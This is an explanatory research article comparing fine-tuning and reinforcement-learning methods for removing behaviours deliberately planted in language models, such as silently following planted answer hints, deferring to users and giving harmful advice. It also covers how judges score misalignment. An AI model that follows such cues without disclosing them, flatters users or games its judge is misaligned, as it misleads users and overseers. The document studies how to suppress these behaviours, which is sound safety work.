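# How well SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO suppress unwanted behaviours in language models

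## What does each of the four methods train a model to do?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for changing how a language model responds after it has learned language from a large body of text. Developers use all four to make models more helpful, more accurate or safer, and can also use them to reduce a specific fault, such as flattering the user or following a misleading hint.

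A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling from those probabilities, one token at a time, produces a response $y$, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

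Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, call a rule like $\pi_\theta$ a policy.

A model has an unwanted behaviour when it gives too much probability to responses that show that behaviour. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, but the prompt contains a planted hint that a professor favours C. The model answers C three times in four when the hint is there, and B otherwise. Removing the behaviour means moving probability from responses that end in C to responses that end in B, ideally without changing the model's answers to other questions.

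### SFT: imitating a correct answer

For SFT, a developer needs a correct worked answer to the hinted question, written by a person or a stronger model, that reasons its way to B despite the note. Training then lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y^*) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \right]$$

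Here $y^*$ is the example answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts with example answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives a low probability to a token in the example answer. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

This is the same next-token loss that developers use in the first, large-scale stage of training, but in SFT they usually compute it only on the response tokens. The model still reads the prompt, so in this example it can learn that the note should not affect the answer. The loss does not explicitly penalise answer C. C's probability falls only because probabilities must sum to one, so any increase for B has to be offset by decreases elsewhere.

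### PPO: scoring the model's own answers

PPO needs the question and a scoring rule, but no worked answer. The rule can be a program that gives 1 to a response ending in B and 0 to anything else. Where no program can check the answer, developers often train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. The language model writes responses to the hinted question, the program or reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This training is on-policy, meaning the responses come from the current version of the model.

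Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed the method at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, the objective, which training raises, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\Big( \rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \Big) \right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

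The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the current batch of responses, and $\rho_t$ measures how much the probability of a token has changed since then. The advantage $A_t$ is positive if the response was better than expected and negative if it was worse. The clip function limits $\rho_t$ to the range between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token that started at 0.10 and has a positive advantage improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.08. Because the objective takes a minimum, the full correction still applies when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged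 0.82. With neither clipping nor any other penalty, the average was −0.39, pulled down by a very low score on one task.

"Better than expected" requires an expectation, and PPO learns one. A second network, the value function $V$, predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. In its simplest form the advantage is

$$A_t = R - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the reward of the finished response. A well-trained value function would predict about 0.25 at the start of a response to the hinted question, so a response that reaches B gets an advantage of +0.75 there and one that reaches C gets −0.25. The prediction changes as the response unfolds. Once the model has written that the professor is probably right, the expected reward is already near zero, and the tokens after that point take little of the blame. Most implementations use a more elaborate estimate that combines prediction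 errors over several steps, but the principle is the same.

PPO for language models usually has one more part, a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The reward at each token becomes

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

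The first term is the score, which is typically zero until the last token. The second term penalises the policy for making a token more likely than the reference model does, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately, and preserves some variety in them.

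Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain change, but clipping compares the policy with its version from one batch ago, while the penalty compares it with the model before any reinforcement learning. In practice the penalty may restrain change more than clipping does. Many developers take only one gradient step (one adjustment of the parameters) per batch, and $\rho_t$ is still 1 at that step. Clipping often does little in that case, according to a chapter summary from Manning, which publishes a 2026 textbook on these methods.

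### GRPO: scoring answers against each other

The value function is PPO's most expensive part. It is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from a score that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaces it with an average. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, the scoring rule gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

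$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. Every token of the response gets this same advantage. The rest of the objective follows PPO. With $c(\rho, A)$ as shorthand for PPO's clipped expression (the minimum of the plain and the clipped product), GRPO averages it over the tokens of each response and over the group, and subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term instead of deducting it from the reward:

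$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \frac{c(\rho_{i,t}, \hat{A}_i) - \beta\, d_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|} \right]$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $d_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token.

Suppose the model answers the hinted question eight times and reaches B twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two correct responses get advantages of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If only one response had reached B, its advantage would be about +2.65. If four had, each would get +1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives rare successes more weight. It also gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses earn the same reward, and some researchers have dropped the division because of this bias. If all eight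 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no gradient.

GRPO was first applied to mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 responses per question and $\beta = 0.04$, which raised its accuracy on the competition-level MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO has since become especially popular for training models to reason. Lambert notes in the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many such projects now switch off the KL penalty. So a result labelled "GRPO" may come from training with or without a reference model.

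### DPO: widening the gap between two answers

DPO trains on pairs of responses. For the hinted question, the preferred response $y_w$ reaches B, and the rejected response $y_l$ follows the hint to C. DPO uses no scoring rule or value function, and it does not sample responses during training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the goal that PPO pursues with its drift penalty: the highest expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it by the exponential of the reward:

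$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, runs over all possible responses and is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

and the awkward term, $\log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities a language model can supply:

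$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, h(x, y_w) - \beta\, h(x, y_l) \big) \big], \qquad h(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The average runs over the pairs in the training data. The log-ratio $h$ measures how much more likely a response is under the current policy than under the reference model.

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside it is the preference margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. A larger $\beta$ corresponds to a stricter limit on drift from the starting model.

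At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the B response and halves that of the C response, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the probability of the B response halves and that of the C response drops to an eighth of its starting value, because the loss depends only on the margin.

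Each pair changes the model less as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The original DPO recipe draws both responses in each pair from the reference model, so the data is on-policy at the first step and steadily less so afterwards. Later practice is less strict about where the responses come from. Lambert describes two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, that were trained on preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, rather than on their own responses.

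### What separates the four

One formula covers all of them. *DeepSeekMath* writes the direction in which each method moves the parameters as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in parameters that makes a token more likely, and $w_t$ says how strongly to make that change, or, if negative, to reverse it. SFT sets $w_t$ to 1 for every token of every example. In PPO and GRPO it follows the advantage. DPO gives the preferred response a positive weight and the rejected one a matching negative weight. The other difference is where the responses in $\mathcal{D}$ come from.

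| | SFT | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for the hinted question | A correct worked answer | The question and a scoring rule | The question and a scoring rule | A correct answer and a hint-following one |
| Source of responses | Fixed | On-policy | On-policy | Fixed |
| Use of bad responses | None | Pushes down those below the value estimate | Pushes down those below the group average | Pushes the rejected one down relative to the preferred one |
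| Limit on drift | None in the loss | Clipping; KL penalty in the reward | Clipping; KL penalty in the objective, often switched off | Reference model and $\beta$ in the loss |
| Cost | One model, no sampling | Policy, value function, reference model and scorer, plus sampling | No value function, but many samples per prompt | Policy and reference model, no sampling |

There is some direct evidence for two of these differences, though it comes from training on mathematics, not from removing a fault. *DeepSeekMath* compares several methods on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, including a form of SFT that trains only on the correct answers among those the starting model wrote. Drawing the answers from the current model instead made little difference early in training but clearly improved results later, when the two models had grown apart. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did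 better still. Both comparisons concern raising accuracy on problems the model can already sometimes solve, and training may affect a fixed habit of following hints differently.

Developers also rarely use one method alone, so the "starting model" for DPO or GRPO is often one that SFT has already trained. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice survey questions along five paths, all starting with SFT. SFT teaches the model to put an option number where the answer belongs, and the later DPO or GRPO stages depend on this.

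### Model organisms

To compare how well the methods suppress an unwanted behaviour, researchers need a model whose behaviour they already understand. In an ordinarily trained model, they may not know what triggers the behaviour, how often it occurs or when it arose. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) points out that unexpected behaviours can appear or return at any stage of training after the first, including when outsiders continue training a released model.

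Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to misbehave in one particular way. For example, they might train an ordinary model to follow planted hints until it does so reliably. They then know the trigger, the right answer to every question and how often the behaviour occurs before treatment, and they can train identical copies with each of SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO. Other groups can repeat the experiment. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* uses two organisms with different triggers, so that its comparison does not depend on a single kind of cue.

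The drawback is that this kind of habit is somewhat artificial. A habit that researchers deliberately instil through brief training on one kind of example may be easier or harder to remove than flattery that a model learned gradually from many users' preferences.

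## How is the suppression of a behaviour measured?

When a model organism follows planted hints, researchers can measure the behaviour by counting answers. Different reasonable ways of counting give different results for the same model.

### Two exploit rates

The raw exploit rate is the share of hinted questions on which the model gives the planted wrong answer. The flip-based exploit rate requires asking each question twice, with and without the hint. It covers only the questions that the model gets right without the hint, and is the share of those on which it switches to the planted answer when the hint is there. Let $a(q)$ be the model's answer to question $q$ without the hint, $a'(q)$ its answer with the hint, $c_q$ the correct option and $h_q$ the planted one. Then

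$$E_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\#\{q : a'(q) = h_q\}}{\#\{q\}}, \qquad E_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\#\{q : a(q) = c_q \text{ and } a'(q) = h_q\}}{\#\{q : a(q) = c_q\}}$$

where # means "the number of".

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, first without hints and then with hints that each name a wrong option. Without hints, it answers 60 correctly, and 12 of its 40 wrong answers happen to match the hinted option. With hints, it chooses the hinted option on 30 questions, of which it had first answered 15 correctly, 12 with that same option, and 3 with another wrong option. The raw rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%, while the flip-based rate counts only the questions first answered correctly, which gives 15 out of 60, or 25%.

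The raw rate includes 12 answers that the model would have given anyway. The flip-based rate excludes those 12, but it also excludes the 3 wrong answers that the hint did change. It uses fewer questions too: out of 200 test questions, it counts about 115 for a model with 57% accuracy and 50 for a model with 25% accuracy.

Two other papers use different measures. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) takes the rate at which the model picks the planted option with a hint and subtracts the rate without one, which gives 18% here. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counts answers that change to the planted option, as a share of all hinted runs. This also gives 18%, but the two measures match only because no answer moved away from the planted option.

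All these counts treat hint-following as yes or no, but a hint's effect is a matter of degree. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju et al., 2026) asked three small reasoning models the same questions hundreds of times, with hints from a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Each kind of hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average amount that hardly depended on how likely the model was to give that answer without the hint. A shift of 1.5, for example, takes an option from 10% to 33%, but from 40% to 75%. The hinted answer becomes the most likely one only in the second case. So if training makes a model surer of the correct answers, its flip-based rate can fall even though hints shift the log-odds as much as before.

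### What the model did before anyone planted the habit

The suppression rate is the fall in the exploit rate after training, in percentage points. If the exploit rate drops from 100% to 34%, the suppression rate is 66 points. The planted behaviour may be fully suppressed even at 34%, because ordinary models also follow hints. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models without planted behaviours, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted wrong answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of hinted runs.

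A 2026 technical report on five training methods planted hint-following in three models until the raw exploit rate was at or near 100%. Some of the hints looked like code from an automatic grader. In a control experiment with these grader hints, SFT brought the rate down to 34%. An untouched model scored 33% on the same test, so by that comparison nothing of the planted habit remained.

Unfortunately the five-method report also gives other baselines. Its control experiment puts untouched models at 33% to 44%, depending on the kind of hint. Its main results for the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, put them at 13% to 25%. It gives no reason for the gap, which matters for the verdict. One way to see this is to divide the fall by the amount that planting added:

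$$\text{share of the planted habit removed} = \frac{E_{\text{organism}} - E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{organism}} - E_{\text{untouched}}}$$

SFT removed 98% of the planted habit if the baseline is 33%, but 81% if the baseline is 19%, the figure in the main results for Qwen3-4B on grader hints.

The formula does not work for GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the three models. This model followed the grader hint 91.5% of the time before planting and 98.5% after, so planting added only 7 points. SFT then lowered the rate by 89 points, at least 82 of which came from a tendency the model already had. This may well be the more useful result, since developers would like to remove the natural tendency too, but it is not evidence about removing a planted one.

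*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* reports a very different starting point for the same model, a flip-based rate of 26.1% before planting. The choice of measure cannot explain the difference, because if only 8.5% of hinted answers avoid the planted option and the model gets at least half the questions right without hints, the flip-based rate must be at least 83%. The questions, the wording of the hints or the way the model answers must therefore differ, so suppression rates from the two sources are not comparable.

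Almost any additional training can change how a model responds to hints. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give the same reasoning whether or not the user suggested an answer, and their measure of hint-following fell from 23% to 3%. It also fell to 16% in a control model that they trained on the same amount of text without any hints, so about a third of the improvement did not come from the hints in the training data. The best baseline is a model that has had similar further training without the part meant to suppress the behaviour, but few studies include one.

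### Low rates from broken models

An exploit rate counts planted answers, so a model that gives no usable answers gets a perfect score. This happened in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* with gradient-ascent unlearning, which runs SFT in reverse on the organism's hint-following examples to make them less likely, while training normally on questions without hints. On Qwen3-4B, it cut the flip-based exploit rate from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any treatment on that model.

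The model answered 0.7% of hinted questions correctly. The questions had between four and ten options, so random guessing would have scored at least 10%. The model had mostly stopped producing valid answers when a hint was present. On questions without hints, its accuracy fell from 46.8% before the treatment to 39.5% after it, so a developer who tested only those questions would have seen a modest loss and missed the failure on hinted ones.

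For this reason the paper judges every treatment by three criteria:

- **Immediate suppression:** how far the behaviour falls straight after the treatment.
- **Durability:** how much of it comes back when training continues, either on the data that created the organism or on unrelated reasoning problems.
- **Preserved capability:** whether the model can still do other tasks, which the paper measures mainly by accuracy on multiple-choice questions with and without hints.

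Gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B does well on the first criterion and fails the third. Measured changes in capability also depend on the baseline, because planting the habit had already cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy without hints from 53.8% to 46.8%. A treated model that scores 47% has kept the accuracy it had just before treatment but is still less accurate than the original model.

The hints in these tests always name a wrong option, so a model could also score 0% by learning never to choose the hinted option, even though it would still be using the hint. Chua and colleagues guarded against this by making their training hints name random options, including the correct one. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* used only wrong hints in training and testing. Its accuracy figures are some evidence that its models didn't learn this, because a model that ruled out the hinted option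 should do better with hints than without, and no treated model clearly did. Testing with correct hints would be a more direct check.

### Scoring open-ended answers

After training on insecure code, the broad-trigger organism in the same paper gives harmful advice in reply to ordinary remarks such as "Hey, I feel bored". There is no planted option to count, so researchers measure this kind of behaviour with a judge, a second language model that scores each response. In the paper, GPT-4o-mini scores 100 responses to each of eight prompts, from 0 (totally misaligned with human values) to 100 (totally aligned). The misalignment rate is the share of the 800 responses that score below 30.

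The scoring of refusals and the choice of cut-off both affect the result. A clear refusal counts as 80, so a model that refused everything would have a misalignment rate of 0% and a mean score of 80, close to the untouched model's 83. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a treatment that reduced the misalignment rate by 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and by 6.7 with a cut-off of 40. The direction of the effect was the same in nearly all runs.

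The choice of judge can matter more. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical responses and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* includes a similar check with three other judges:

| Judge | Untouched model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
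| Qwen3-235B | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13.0% | 12.1% |

The SFT-treated model is about six times as misaligned as the untreated one according to the first judge, but slightly less misaligned according to the third. All three judges still ranked the paper's three main treatments in the same order, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the rates themselves. Separately, a model trained against a judge may learn to satisfy that judge in particular.

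Incoherent text can make the measured rate of misalignment too high or too low. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that a judge may score gibberish as misaligned, which makes the rate rise as a model loses fluency. If researchers instead count gibberish as not misaligned, the rate falls as the model breaks down, much as it did with gradient ascent. A common solution, which *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses, is to score coherence separately and drop incoherent responses before computing the rate. Researchers who do this should also report how many responses remain.

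Even a well-measured rate covers only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on the standard eight prompts and on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. The two measures of how much each model had changed had a correlation of 0.84. But models trained on insecure code became measurably more discriminatory, even though their average rate on the eight prompts was zero. A near-zero rate after suppression could miss a similar change. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, a second test with 48 different prompts gave rates within a point of the first for the treatments it covered, so the results are less likely to be due to a quirk of the original eight prompts. However, the second test used the same kind of overall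 score, so it could not reveal a change in one specific behaviour.

The natural baseline for a misalignment rate is above zero. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and their judge rated 4.5% to 5.9% of the model's coherent responses as misaligned.

### Seeds and test-set size

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* bases its narrow-trigger results on 200 question pairs, with one answer to each version of the question. For GPT-OSS-20B, about 115 of these pairs count towards the flip-based rate, so the difference between 6% and 2% is about five pairs.

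Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the usual formula for error bars tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred test items, and an interval of no width when the rate is exactly 0%. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives reasonable results near zero. With no flips in 115 questions, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 3%. With two flips it runs from about 0.5% to 6%, and with seven from about 3% to 12%. Comparing two methods on the same questions gives somewhat more precision than these separate intervals suggest.

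The 800 responses in the open-ended test are also less informative than their number suggests, because they come from only eight prompts. A misalignment rate of 12.5% could mean that every prompt occasionally produces a misaligned response, or that one prompt always does and the other seven never do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends error bars that account for this grouping, and reports that they can be more than three times as wide as those that ignore it.

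Training adds another source of chance. Each run starts from a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples and, in PPO and GRPO, which responses the model samples. In the five-method report, GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B with the grader hint had suppression rates of 82, 77 and 0 points with three different seeds. The average, 53, is not close to any of them. Many other conditions in that report have only one or two runs, so a success or failure there could be luck. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* uses three seeds for its main comparisons, and the "±" after each result is the standard deviation across those seeds. It reflects variation from training but not from the choice of test questions, which were the same every time.

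## Which method removes a planted shortcut when all train on the same questions?

The five-method report appears to be the only study that compares SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO on this task. SFT did clearly best, cutting the exploit rate by an average of 83 percentage points, against 14 for PPO, 12 for GRPO and 9 for DPO. The PPO and GRPO averages combine near-total successes with complete failures, and other figures in the report suggest that SFT's lead is much smaller on new questions.

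### The experiment

The researchers used three open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose names include their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. They planted three habits in each model, one at a time, which makes nine conditions. Each habit involves multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions on academic subjects, and a hint that points to an answer. In the grader condition, the hint is a snippet of Python code that seems to come from an automatic marking program. In the metadata condition, it is a block of XML, a format for labelled data, with the answer in one of the fields. In the authority condition, an invented expert gives an opinion.

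The researchers planted a habit by running SFT for three epochs (passes through the data) on hinted questions paired with answers that followed the hint. The raw exploit rate rose to between 98.5% and 100%, and the models almost never mentioned the hint in their responses. The researchers then tried to remove the habit with each method, using hinted questions and the correct answers.

The researchers used the same pool of 2,000 MMLU questions to plant the shortcut and to try to remove it. They reserved another 500 for later training and 1,031 only for evaluation. They also tested the models on 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They trained the two small models locally and GPT-OSS-20B on Tinker, a cloud service from Thinking Machines Lab.

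### A fifth method: self-distillation

The report also tests self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It cites no source for the method, but *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of the same name for teaching a model new skills without weakening old ones. SDFT needs a worked example for each question, like SFT, but trains the model on its own responses, like PPO and GRPO.

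One model plays two roles. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher sees the question and the worked example $c$, with an instruction to answer in its own words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by lowering the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)} \right]$$

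This amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that the model supplies. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. Suppose that on the hinted question the student gives C, the planted answer, a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. If the worked example leads the teacher to give B 0.9 and C 0.1, the reward is about +4.5 for B and −2.3 for C. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the student can learn about B without sampling it. But if the teacher still gives C 0.99 and B 0.01 after the example, both rewards are zero and the student learns nothing.

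The method therefore depends on the example changing the teacher's behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this by having an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choose the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it saw an example. With the example, it also stayed closer to its original behaviour than a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

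A model organism is a harder case because its teacher has the planted habit too, and the hint is still in the prompt. The five-method report attributes SDFT's failures to a weak teacher signal, which is consistent with this explanation. Staying close to the starting model also helps less when the starting model's behaviour is the problem.

### Results

The table gives the suppression rate for each condition in percentage points, with the number of runs in brackets. The report doesn't give the number of runs for GPT-OSS-20B.

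| Method | Planted habit | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Grader | 62.5 (3) | 93.3 (2) | 89.0 |
| | Metadata | 73.6 (3) | 87.8 (2) | 87.5 |
| | Authority | 70.6 (3) | 94.4 (2) | 90.0 |
| PPO | Grader | 0.0 (1) | 49.7 (3) | 1.5 |
| | Metadata | 0.0 (1) | 75.4 (3) | 0.5 |
| | Authority | 0.0 (3) | 0.0 (3) | 0.0 |
| GRPO | Grader | 0.0 (1) | 53.1 (3) | 0.0 |
| | Metadata | 0.0 (1) | 57.2 (3) | 0.5 |
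| | Authority | 0.0 (3) | 0.0 (3) | 0.0 |
| DPO | Grader | 0.0 (3) | 2.5 (2) | 1.0 |
| | Metadata | 3.7 (3) | 0.6 (2) | 68.0 |
| | Authority | 0.0 (3) | 0.0 (2) | 2.0 |
| SDFT | Grader | 8.2 (3) | 70.4 (2) | – |
| | Metadata | 0.1 (3) | 22.5 (2) | – |
| | Authority | 0.1 (3) | 11.4 (3) | – |

SFT has the highest average in all nine conditions. On Llama-3.2-3B with grader hints, it left an exploit rate of about 7%, below the model's 25% rate before the shortcut was planted.

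The report also includes a control, apparently on Qwen3-4B, in which models with no planted shortcut received further ordinary SFT. These models followed the hints 28% to 30% of the time, compared with 26% to 34% for the SFT-treated organisms. The similar rates support the view that SFT removed what planting had added, although the report's baselines for models with no planted shortcut are inconsistent. The comparison is least precise for the authority habit, where the treated organisms had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across runs.

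DPO changed the exploit rate by only about 1 point on average in eight of the nine conditions. In the ninth, GPT-OSS-20B with metadata hints, it cut the rate from 99% to 31%, well below the untouched model's 88.5%. SDFT worked well in one condition, Llama-3.2-3B with grader hints, and did almost nothing on Qwen3-4B.

### Reinforcement learning either works or does nothing

The combined average for PPO and GRPO, 13 points, describes hardly any actual run. Every success came from Llama-3.2-3B with grader or metadata hints, and even there the outcome depended on the seed:

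- **GRPO, grader hints:** 82, 77 and 0 points.
- **GRPO, metadata hints:** 87 points with one seed and 0 with another. The average of 57 implies about 84 for the third.
- **PPO, grader hints:** at least 73 points with two seeds and 0 with the third.
- **PPO, metadata hints:** 98, 96 and 32 points.

The report describes the results as either close to zero or between 50 and 98, but the PPO run at 32 falls in between. The two best PPO runs beat SFT's average in the same condition, so reinforcement learning can remove this habit thoroughly when it works. Seed 456 produced all three of the zeros above, but PPO removed 96 points of the metadata habit with the same seed, so an unlucky seed doesn't explain the failures.

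PPO and GRPO never removed the authority habit. They scored zero in all 12 runs on the small models and again on GPT-OSS-20B. In the training logs of the failed runs, every response to a given question followed the hint and earned the same reward.

Two other studies suggest that these zeros depend on the particular organisms. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* found that GRPO cut the flip-based exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 70.3% to 6.6%, so model size cannot explain why GRPO failed in the five-method report. GRPO probably did better here partly because the habit was weaker to begin with, which left more responses for the reward to favour. This study also trained without a KL penalty, whereas the five-method report attributes some of the weakness of PPO and GRPO to its KL penalty. The two sources agree on Qwen3-4B, where GRPO alone also failed in this study,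 leaving a flip-based rate of 74.8%.

The second study concerns flattery and deference, the closest match to the authority habit. *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, a blog post about one person's experiments, describes planting such behaviour in Qwen3-8B. The planted model gave up 60% of its correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", compared with 26% for the original. GRPO reduced the figure to 8% and DPO to 26%. Both methods therefore worked on a habit that the model often did not show. The evidence is weak, because the GRPO figure comes from the best of four differently configured runs. The treated model also answered only 53% of plain factual questions correctly, compared with 62% for the original. Still, the result makes it likely that reinforcement learning can reduce deference to other people's opinions.

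### Do data and compute matter?

The experiment cannot support the report's conclusion that "the training algorithm (not the data or compute)" determines whether a planted habit persists. It changed the method and kept the pool of questions the same, which is a good way to compare methods but doesn't show what other data would do. The training signals also differed, although the report calls them equivalent. SFT used the correct answer to every question, while PPO and GRPO used only scores, which give little information about the correct answer if the model never writes it.

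The evidence on compute is also limited. The report does not describe giving each method the same number of updates or the same computing budget, whereas *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* matched the number of updates. The report does include a DPO sweep over 36 settings, with four values of $\beta$ and 2, 5 or 10 epochs. Suppression was zero in 35 of them and 0.6 points in the other, so longer DPO training is unlikely to help for small models with grader or metadata hints. The sweep left out the authority habit and GPT-OSS-20B, and it did not vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

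The learning rate can determine whether a method works. In *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, GRPO changed nothing over 576 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the successful run used a rate 20 times higher. DPO might not respond the same way in the five-method report, but that report's sweep didn't include learning rates, so it is weak evidence that DPO's failure is structural.

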